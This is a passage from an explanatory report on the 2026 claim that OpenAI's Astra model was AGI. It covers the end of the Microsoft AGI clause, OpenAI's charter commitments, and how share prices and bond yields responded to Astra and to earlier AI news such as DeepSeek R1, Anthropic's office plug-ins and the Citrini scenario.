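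A panel would probably have leaned towards refusing or waiting in a close case, because Microsoft would lose income and rights if the panel wrongly verified AGI, and might sue, whereas a wrong refusal would only extend the existing terms. That caution would have made a positive verdict unusually persuasive to outsiders, but it would also have put the official date of AGI well after the real one.

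### The end of the clause

OpenAI and Microsoft amended the contract two months after saying that nothing had changed. The terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April do not mention AGI or the panel. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". GeekWire cites a report that puts the cap at $38 billion, which at a 20% rate corresponds to $190 billion of revenue.

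Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. GeekWire later reported that the companies had removed the provision that could have denied Microsoft access to future models.

Tech Trenches counted 129 days between the new terms and "Welcome to the AGI era", but declined to treat the sequence as proof of a motive. The April deal has ordinary commercial explanations. It allowed OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud provider, and Amazon quickly moved to offer OpenAI's models. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Both companies also avoided a dispute over the meaning of "AGI" that neither could be sure of winning.

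Without the clause, people had one less reason to distrust claims about AGI. If Brockman had made his remarks a year earlier, people would have asked whether OpenAI was trying to escape its obligations to Microsoft. By September, OpenAI owed the same amount whether or not it declared AGI, and Microsoft no longer had a contractual reason to deny that OpenAI had reached it.

But the same change also made declaring AGI less risky for OpenAI. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have had to submit its claim to a panel of experts who could reject it, and Microsoft had the money and lawyers to contest a doubtful claim. After the change, Brockman could offer a personal opinion and leave the decision to customers. It is uncertain how well the panel would have worked, and it might have kept its reasons confidential. Still, outsiders would have learned more from even a short ruling by people who had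 seen the evidence than they did from the briefing.

The companies could have kept the independent expert panel and had OpenAI promise to submit any declaration to it, with no payments depending on the result. That would have removed most of the temptation while keeping most of the benefit. But OpenAI would have had little reason to ask for a verdict, because the money made verification worth having under the October agreement.

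### Other duties that depend on AGI

Musk, who was suing OpenAI, testified at the trial about an even more drastic arrangement. He recalled that in early discussions about a for-profit arm, the plan was for it to cease to exist once AGI was "figured out" (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). If OpenAI had adopted such a rule, everyone with a stake in the for-profit arm would have had a reason never to admit that AGI had arrived.

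The attorneys general of California and Delaware took nearly the opposite approach when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. They obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, considers the most important to be a requirement that directors making safety and security decisions consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty applies whether or not anyone has declared AGI, so directors cannot avoid it by disputing what counts as AGI.

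OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, so the duty would begin before AGI existed. The promise had some legal weight because when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it made advancing the charter's aims that company's primary fiduciary obligation. OpenAI later cited the promise, together with the cap on investors' returns, as a way to align its incentives with a good outcome.

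OpenAI has little incentive to keep its promise to step aside, because it would have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, and then give up its own business. The charter does not appoint anyone else to make that judgement. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed out that the principles OpenAI published on 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft terms, do not mention stepping aside. They refer more loosely to working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Yet the charter was still in place in September, according to Tech Trenches, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound.

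In January 2026, Amodei forecast that AI might surpass people at everything within one or two years, which came close to the charter's suggested trigger. If OpenAI had shared his confidence and thought Anthropic was ahead, it would have had to consider helping a company it was competing with for customers. Brockman, however, personally believed that OpenAI had already reached AGI. If he was right, no rival could trigger the promise, because it applies only when another project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does.

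## Share prices and interest rates after the Astra claim

Investors were among the few people who could act on the Astra claim within hours, by buying or selling. But the main American share indexes moved only modestly in the first days, and most of that movement probably had other causes.

### The first trading days

On Thursday 3 September, the day Astra launched, the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 1.1% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 1.4%. Microsoft gained 2.7%. Reporters credited the gains to news other than Astra. *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street as bond yields ease* (Veiga, 2026) cites falling bond yields and remarks by a Federal Reserve governor that made an interest rate rise seem less likely. *Dow Jumps 624 Points as Treasury Yields, Rate-Hike Odds Drop* (Venema, 2026) also cites strong results from the software company Snowflake. Nvidia rose 1.8%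 after announcing that it would buy Hugging Face, an AI platform, for $13 billion.

Friday was the first full trading day after the launch. The S&P 500 fell 0.4% and the Nasdaq 0.3%, while technology companies in the S&P 500 gained 0.2%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as strong jobs report boosts rate hike bets* (2026) attributed the overall fall mainly to employment figures. American employers had added 162,000 jobs in August, compared with the 53,000 economists expected, so traders thought the Federal Reserve was more likely to raise interest rates.

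Huang posted on Sunday that AGI had arrived, and American markets were closed on Monday for Labor Day. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on Tuesday 8 September CoreWeave rose 15%, SoftBank rose 2% and Nvidia fell 2%. CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI, and SoftBank is a large investor in OpenAI. The 15% was probably CoreWeave's gain at some point during the day, because *CoreWeave (NASDAQ:CRWV) Shares Up 11.7%* (Walen, 2026) gives a rise from $89.36 to $99.83, with a high of $104.59. On Thursday the shares opened at $89.91, less than 1% above their price before Huang's post, according to *CoreWeave (NASDAQ:CRWV) Shares Gap Down* (Wilder, 2026).

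Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that investors were responding if one looked beyond Nvidia. The companies whose shares rose depend heavily on OpenAI, and he thought Astra had given OpenAI the leading model for the first time in about a year. That would help OpenAI's backers and suppliers whether or not anyone believed Astra was AGI. Luria argued that Nvidia had become too big to grow much and that traders sold it to buy shares like CoreWeave. He may be right, but he could have explained a rise in Nvidia just as easily. Nvidia's shares had also slipped 0.3% after Huang declared AGI in March.

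By 6 October the Nasdaq was 4.1% above its close on 4 September and the S&P 500 was 1.3% above, both at record highs, according to figures in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). The Dow Jones average, which depends less on technology companies, had fallen 3.5%. Enthusiasm for AI probably contributed to the difference, but other news may also have moved prices that month. For example, ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 9/11/2026* (2026) linked a rebound in the week after Labor Day to oil prices.

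### What an event study would need

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves a price. They first use earlier prices to work out how a share normally moves with the market. The part of its move that this relationship does not explain is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ),

where *R* is the share's return, *R*ₘ is the market's return, *α* is the share's usual drift and *β* is how strongly it usually follows the market. Suppose Nvidia normally moves 1.5% when the market moves 1%, with no drift. On 3 September the market rose 1.1%, so Nvidia should have risen 1.65% anyway. Its abnormal return was then only about 0.15%, and some of that may have come from the Hugging Face deal.

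Researchers then check whether the abnormal return is large for that share. CoreWeave fell about 5% the day after its jump and opened another 5% lower the day after that, so big moves were not unusual for it that week. Researchers also average over many events so that unrelated news tends to cancel out. With 25 independent events, the random part of the average is a fifth as large as with one.

The Astra claim was a single event without a clear date. OpenAI had been releasing alarming news about the model since 7 August, Brockman made his remarks on 3 September and Huang posted on 6 September. Commentators picked out CoreWeave after its shares had jumped, but some AI company's shares jump in most weeks. The first few days of trading rule out a general panic or a huge boom, which investors might have produced if they had suddenly become convinced that the economy was about to transform, but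 they do not rule out an effect of one or two per cent. Investors can react to AI news, as the sell-offs of January 2025 and February 2026 showed.

### Why interest rates might be a better signal

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that shares are "a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things". He would look for signs of AGI in real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. In the United States, investors can observe them fairly directly from TIPS, government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

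Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set out the reasoning. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and a good reason to borrow. If many people think this way, lenders become scarce and borrowers have to pay more. In the simplest model,

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* is how strongly people want to smooth their consumption over time. A high *γ* means that an extra dollar is worth much less to people once they are rich. Economists usually put *γ* somewhere between 0.5 and 5.

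Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. If investors see a one-in-five chance of the faster growth, the average rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 11%, or 4.6%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as causing growth above 30% a year, which would give a rate above 31%.

A long-term bond would react less than this average suggests, because investors average what the bond is worth in each case. Suppose growth will settle permanently at either 2% or 10%. A promise of $100 in thirty years is worth about $41 today if the first case brings an interest rate of 3%, and about $4 if the second brings a rate of 11%. With a one-in-five chance of 10% growth, it is worth about $34, a yield of 3.7%. A substantial chance of explosive growth might therefore add only 0.7 percentage points to a thirty-year yield, and a war or a budget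 deficit could easily hide that.

Interest rates also rise if investors expect a catastrophe. Money saved for 2040 is useless to someone who dies in 2035, so a risk of extinction has the same effect as greater impatience. In the simple model, a 2% chance of extinction each year adds about two percentage points to the rate. Interest rates may therefore be a good way to tell whether investors expect either a golden age or a disaster, but they can't be used to tell which.

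Chow and colleagues also looked for the link between growth and real interest rates in actual data. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following decade or two. In forecast data from up to 89 countries, real rates were also higher where forecasters expected more growth. Chow and colleagues admit that the data points in the four-country comparison are not independent. None of these countries has ever grown at anything like 30% a year, so the evidence is of little help in judging whether the relationship would hold at that rate.

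In their original January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used interest rates and other asset prices in much the same way.

Rates have risen a lot since then. Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) put the thirty-year real yield at 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced that bond in 2010. Halperin said real rates had climbed three to four percentage points since 2021 and attributed some of the rise to spending by the big cloud companies, at around 2% of GDP a year. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows big jumps in real rates after President Trump's tariff announcement and after the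 start of the war with Iran, so AI was not the only cause.

Growth expectations can't be read directly from the level of interest rates. In the worked example, a real rate of about 3% goes with ordinary growth of 2%. The ten-year TIPS auction in July 2026 produced a yield of 2.5%. The yield in 2021 was 3.5 points lower, at about −1%, which in the same example would mean that investors expected the economy to shrink by 2% a year, though hardly anyone did. Changes in rates around AI news are more informative, since impatience and government borrowing rarely change much in a few days.

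### Why shares can fall when growth rises

A share is a claim on future dividends, and a higher interest rate makes future dividends worth less today. If dividends grow at a constant rate, the standard formula is

price = dividend / (*r* − *g*),

where *r* is now the return investors require on the share and *g* is the growth of its dividends. With a dividend of $4, a required return of 6% and growth of 2%, the share is worth $100. If the required return rises to 10% and this company's dividends grow no faster than before, the price halves to $50. If its dividend growth also rises to 6%, the price returns to $100.

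The result depends heavily on *γ*. In the table, the same share starts at $100 and AI is assumed to add four percentage points to economic growth, which raises the required return by 4*γ* percentage points.

| *γ* | New required return | Price if dividends keep growing at 2% | Price if dividends grow at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | $67 | $200 |
| 1 | 10% | $50 | $100 |
| 2 | 14% | $33 | $50 |

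Even a company that shares fully in the boom can lose half its value, and many companies would not share fully. Halperin pointed out that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave AI developers about as profitable as Uber and Lyft, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was yet listed on a stock exchange. A 2% fall in Nvidia's shares is therefore poor evidence that investors doubted Huang, and equally poor evidence that they believed him, since Halperin himself thought Astra had added little to real interest rates.

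### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract. In his model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares also grows, from 6% to over 20%. The simple formula uses average growth across everybody, but AI may make the owners of risky assets rich while people who live mainly on wages become poorer. Those workers then want to save for hard times, so they buy safe bonds and accept a low return.

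This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use bonds as a warning of AGI. A year earlier, however, Maresca (2025) published a different model in which households value wealth for the strategic advantage it brings. In that model, expecting transformative AI could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough. The same economist got opposite results from two reasonable sets of assumptions, so I would not treat either direction as theory's settled prediction.

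Other exceptions depend on what people would buy with their new wealth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" is not a single thing. This could matter, for example, because growth brings new products as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expects to be able to buy a treatment for ageing in 2040 has a strong reason to save, however rich they expect to be. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. So could a strong concern with status, because getting richer along with everyone else would not make an extra dollar feel less valuable. In both cases, a risk of extinction would still raise rates.

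Uncertainty also pushes interest rates down, because people save more when they are unsure what is coming. In a slightly fuller version of the formula, the rate falls by half of *γ*² times the variance of growth. If *γ* is 2 and the standard deviation of growth rises from 2 to 10 percentage points, the rate drops by almost two points. That could offset much of the rise in rates that optimism about growth would cause. Federal Reserve policymakers have debated what AI will do to interest rates (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026).

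### What bond yields did around thirty model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) provides the best evidence on how bond investors react to new models. It covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It uses bonds because their payments are fixed, so their prices mainly reflect how investors value future money rather than how well a particular company will do.

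The researchers tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. Because these periods often overlap, they used a regression to divide each day's change in yields among the releases near it. They then repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see how often chance would produce a change as large as the one they found.

Yields *fell* around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access. Within 15 trading days either side of a release, a change this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. For the longer 30-day period, the figure was 13%. A second test, which does not assume that release dates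 are random, gave weaker results of 8% and 15%. The pattern is probably real over the shorter period, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by whether the expected date of AGI on Metaculus, a public prediction site, had moved earlier or later. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 "good news" releases, and yields did not change significantly around the others. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved much as they did around random dates, so their muted response to Astra was fairly typical.

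Halperin told Roytburg that the falling yields suggested new models had, on average, disappointed investors. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title's question with "No", based on an earlier version of the study that covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The later split makes disappointment harder to believe, because if it were the cause, yields should have fallen most after the releases that made forecasters less optimistic. The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with disappointment. In a simple model with *γ* at 2, the average release would have cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Thirty such cuts add up to almost 1.5 points, which is most of the growth that people normally expect.

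Yields would also fall if investors came to see extreme outcomes, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, as less likely. In the same model, a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of such an outcome after each release could explain the fall. But signs of faster progress would be an odd reason to think either outcome less likely. Changes in the relative prices of ordinary bonds and TIPS also suggest that this cannot be the whole explanation.

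Several economists have proposed ways for good AI news to lower yields, including Maresca's argument about unequal gains. Ricardo Caballero of MIT suggests that AI enriches people who save a large share of their wealth and put some of those savings into safe bonds. Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against a government default, which counts somewhat against this idea. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* combines extra demand for safe assets with better government finances and concludes that AI may be good for bonds over the medium term. PIMCO manages bond funds, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

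The results also depend on which model releases a study covers. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. AI progress as a whole may therefore affect yields less than a study of closed models suggests.

After the Astra claim, the ten-year Treasury yield rose instead. It was 4.77% on 3 September and stayed at or above 5.28% throughout 6 October, a rise of half a percentage point within the six weeks that Andrews and Farboodi examined. The rise could reflect higher expected inflation, which these yields include, rather than a new expectation of AGI-like growth. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/23/2026* (2026) linked pressure from the bond market to a strong economic report that raised worries about inflation. Astra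 was also a single release during a war and an oil shock, so it can neither confirm nor overturn an average over thirty releases.

### Disbelief, old news or no way to profit

The simplest explanation for the small reaction is that investors, like most experts, did not believe the claim about Astra. But they could also have believed it and still doubted that Astra would transform the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual GDP growth of only 2.5%, compared with standard forecasts of about 2%. Experts expected growth of around 4% if AI progress was rapid.

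Karger and colleagues report that economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance in the survey, which ended in February 2026. If Astra had doubled that to 28%, and rapid progress means growth of 4% instead of 2.5%, expected growth would rise by 0.14 × 1.5, or about 0.2 percentage points. With *γ* at 1, the real interest rate would rise by the same amount. A rise of that size would be hard to detect even if Astra greatly impressed investors, because the ten-year Treasury yield rose by more than twice as much over the following month.

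Investors may also have already priced in the news. This is plausible for AI companies' profits. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, and its shares already reflected expectations of enormous demand. It is much less plausible that investors had priced in explosive growth. Altman and Amodei have talked of growth of 5%, 10% or more, which by Halperin's rule of thumb would mean real rates near 10% at the upper end, but real yields were around 3% or below. Unless Maresca is right that AGI would lower rates, investors had not priced in such growth.

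Investors who believed the claim could have bet on rising interest rates, though some may have seen no good way to profit. They could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic on a stock exchange, and financial gains would be worth little in a world of extinction or unlimited abundance. But if the real yield on a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises from 3% to 4%, its price falls by about a quarter, and anyone who has sold it short makes a large profit. Short sellers could make that profit once other investors started to expect AGI, without waiting for it to arrive.

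A fund that bets against bonds may run out of money before the bet pays off, because it has to cover its losses whenever yields fall, and yields usually fell around earlier model releases. This could keep a convinced minority of investors from moving prices much, but it can't explain why the majority stayed calm. Doubt about explosive growth, together with the high AI profits investors already expected before Astra, explains that better. Ordinary savers who took Brockman at his word had even less to go on, since they could not work out from the theory whether to buy or sell bonds.

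## Two AI announcements that did move share prices: January 2025 and February 2026

Investors have reacted far more strongly to AI news in which nobody claimed to have built AGI than to the Astra claim. In January 2025 Nvidia lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value in a day over a cheap Chinese model. In February 2026 investors sold off software, data and payment companies after Anthropic released a set of office tools and a small research firm published a piece of fiction.

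### DeepSeek's quiet first week

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company affiliated with a hedge fund, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download it, and it was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science. Taboga (2026) argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that R1's price set it apart. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Training the underlying model reportedly cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, compared with a common estimate of $79 million for GPT-4.

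Machine-learning researchers paid attention at once, but the wider public reaction peaked only a week later, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American App Store. Taboga finds that share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, once adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. The model and its prices had been public all week. Most fund managers probably could not judge the technical claims themselves, but they could understand an app ranking.

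On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell from $142.62 to $118.51, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. The Edge Singapore put the loss in market value at $589 billion, more than twice the previous record for any American company.

Investors had assumed that better AI would need ever more computing power. If DeepSeek could match the leaders on a small budget, the industry's plans for buying chips looked excessive. The selling spread along the supply chain. Dataconomy's *1 trillion dollars disappear from U.S. markets as Nvidia crumbles* (2025) lists falls of 18% at the chip designer Broadcom and 20% at Siemens Energy, which makes power equipment. These figures seem to come from the middle of the trading day. Some companies that buy chips did well, since cheaper AI would save them money.

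The table compares Taboga's figures for R1 with those for Kimi K3, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released in July 2026.

| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
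| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | n/a | −35.1% |

Kimi K3 was also close to the best models at the time, but Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output and did not claim to have made AI radically cheaper. Chinese developers selling similar models therefore had the heaviest losses. Taboga did not adjust the figures for other news, which in July included renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

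Investors were mostly wrong about what R1 meant for chips. If the cost of a task falls by 90%, total spending on computing still rises as long as people run more than ten times as many tasks. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, weekly use grew fourteenfold in the year after R1. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months of 2026. Its shares did not close above their 24 January price until June 2025, partly because President Trump's tariffs caused a general market slump in April.

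Share prices also don't usually fall sharply when a new model is released. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by leading developers. From the day before a release to the day after, the shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive by about 1.1% on average.

### The office tools of February 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026 Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work. One of them reviews contracts, tracks compliance and sorts confidentiality agreements, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. By the following Tuesday investors were selling shares in companies that seemed to do similar work. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, was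 down almost 18% at one point. Its European competitor RELX fell 14% and the online legal service LegalZoom 19.7%. The financial data company FactSet and the advertising group Omnicom each fell more than 10%.

The plug-ins extended an existing agent, but they made it much easier to see whose products it might replace. Many software companies also charge per user, so a law firm that needs fewer lawyers buys fewer subscriptions, even if the software is still better than any AI replacement. Investors already had some of these concerns, since Thomson Reuters shares had lost about 22% in 2025.

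Over the next few weeks investors looked for other companies that AI might hurt, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop sharply as investors hunt for companies* (2026). On 20 February Anthropic announced a tool that finds and repairs security flaws in software, and shares in security companies fell. *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* points out that Google and OpenAI already had similar tools, so investors seem to have reacted more to the announcement than to any new ability.

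### A memo from 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, written as a memo from June 2028. It opens with the statement that it is "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, AI has succeeded beyond most people's hopes, but American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak.

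In the scenario, the trouble starts in software, where large companies can now threaten to build their own tools with coding agents, so their suppliers have to offer discounts. The suppliers also lose subscriptions when customers lay off staff, and they respond by cutting their own staff and buying more AI. In one of Citrini's examples, a company cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall. Spending on AI can therefore keep growing while the economy shrinks.

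The people who lose their jobs then spend less. Citrini says white-collar workers hold half of American jobs and account for about three quarters of discretionary spending. A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber for $45,000, and newcomers like her push down other drivers' pay. Meanwhile, AI shopping agents compare every price and avoid card fees, which hurts DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express.

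Loans that investment firms took out to buy software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing, begin to default in 2027. Lenders also start to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market, which depends on the same professionals' incomes. Companies with falling sales automate more jobs to protect their profits, and the cycle repeats with what Citrini calls "no natural brake".

On Monday 23 February, American Express fell 7.2%, Capital One 8.8% and the private-equity firm KKR 8.9%, according to *Stock Market Update*. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) noted that many of the companies Citrini had named fell. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

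Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) also attributes the fall to Trump's threat to raise global tariffs to 15% and to growing tension with Iran. IBM shares fell 13%, their worst day since October 2000, but The Edge Singapore connected this to Anthropic's announcement that Claude Code could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers.

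Investors also do not seem to have believed the whole scenario. TheStreet's *Global intelligence crisis takes the market down* lists retailers among the day's safe havens, an unlikely choice for investors who expected consumer spending to collapse. The selling makes more sense if investors accepted that AI could hurt software and payment companies but doubted that it would bring down the economy.

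The next day Anthropic announced integrations with several of the companies it had seemed to threaten, including Docusign, FactSet and Salesforce. Software shares jumped, though they did not make up their earlier losses.

### What economists made of the scenario

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. One such fundamental is that all output is somebody's income. When a company saves on wages, the money goes to its owners, its AI suppliers or its customers, whereas Citrini writes of "Ghost GDP" that never circulates. In Citrini's scenario, new delivery apps pass 90–95% of the delivery fee to drivers, so drivers gain much of what DoorDash loses. Still, wealthy owners tend to spend a smaller share of their income than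 the workers AI replaces, so total spending could fall for a while unless lower interest rates or government spending made up the difference.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) formally models how sensible companies could together ruin their own customers. Suppose replacing a worker saves a company $30,000 but costs the ten companies in its industry $50,000 in lost sales, spread evenly. The company that automates bears only $5,000 of the loss and comes out $25,000 ahead, while the ten together are $20,000 worse off. Each company therefore has a reason to automate even if all of them foresee the combined loss. The paper proposes a tax on automation equal to the loss that falls on others. But the model's basic version assumes that company owners spend nothing on the industry's products, which critics of Citrini would dispute.

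*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70% of a human wage. It rose by 9.2 points when AI cost as much as a human, entirely because companies hired fewer people. Cheaper AI raised unemployment less because it led companies to expand. Citrini's account leaves out this limit on job losses, although a four-point rise in unemployment would still be painful.

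The first events in the scenario have not happened. In Citrini's scenario, American job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, but they rose to 7.7 million that month, the most since May 2024, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Citrini also expected the ten-year Treasury yield to start falling from 4.3% towards 3.2% around then. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports a yield of 5.08% on 2 December. But most of the imagined crisis happens in 2027, so it is too early to dismiss the rest.

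### Separating the COBOL news from the scenario

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) uses an event study to examine how news about AI agents affected 31 companies. Eight, including IBM and Accenture, sell services for old computer systems. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that may rely on such systems. The other seven are large software and infrastructure companies used as the benchmark. Over the three trading days centred on 24 February, the service companies fell 6.4% relative to the benchmark and the financial companies fell 2.6%.

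The fall in financial companies' shares is odd, because a bank should save money if AI makes its old software cheaper to replace. Over 24 and 25 February, the service companies lost only 0.9% and the financial companies gained 0.3%, so nearly all of the fall came on 23 February. Investors also reacted to Citrini's memo that day, which is a likely explanation because Gong's financial group includes American Express and Capital One. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the COBOL announcement from that of the memo or the tariff threat. Gong presents the study as exploratory, and the extra fall among service companies was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

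### The Nasdaq's fall in November 2026

The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, its worst day since April 2025, and reporters mostly blamed politics and financing. Two days earlier, the Democrats had won control of Congress and many governorships. *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that voters also passed most of 41 local measures to slow data centre construction. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the American capacity planned for 2028. It also describes worries that higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller companies to keep borrowing.

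The pattern of losses fits this explanation. On 4 November the S&P 500 rose 1.6%, but the power company Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, fell 13%. The next day semiconductor shares lost 12%, while Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2.2%. OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model on the day of the crash, but even *New AI Models Launch as Nasdaq Plunges 5.52%* (Voss, 2026) attributes the fall to regulation and the cost of building data centres.

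The election alone cannot explain the fall, since investors knew the results on the day the market rose. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) also cautions that news coverage did not establish it as the only cause. The Nasdaq had been sliding since early October, and debt had made some companies fragile. If a company owns $100 million of data centres and owes $80 million, a 10% fall in their value halves what its shareholders own. CoreWeave and its competitor Nebius had each lost at least half their market value in a month. By 5 November it cost about $12.70 a year to insure $100 of CoreWeave's debt against default. If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, that price implies roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year, or somewhat less because insurers also want a profit.

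Central bankers had seen this danger. Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026) reports that on 1 October Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that the AI boom could cause market shocks, and that the Bank put AI debt issued in 2026 at about $450 billion. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that four days after the crash he named overvalued returns, late profits and weaker public trust as dangers. Later that month the Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies' AI-related bond sales would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that this was about 8% of all bonds sold by financially sound companies.

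AI shares had partly recovered by early December, but on 2 December the S&P 500 was still 3.7% below its 4 November level. Capability still mattered for individual companies. Alphabet gained 7.4% on 30 November after analysts at Jefferies ranked its new Gemini model among the best, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

### A company to sell

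The S&P 500 fell only 0.8% on the day of the legal-software rout and 1% on the Monday after Citrini's memo. Investors were mainly moving money out of particular companies, and in each case they could say which companies would be hurt and how. Brockman's remarks about Astra didn't point them to any such company, because an AI that can operate any software threatens no single product. The most obvious trade after Huang's post was to *buy* CoreWeave.

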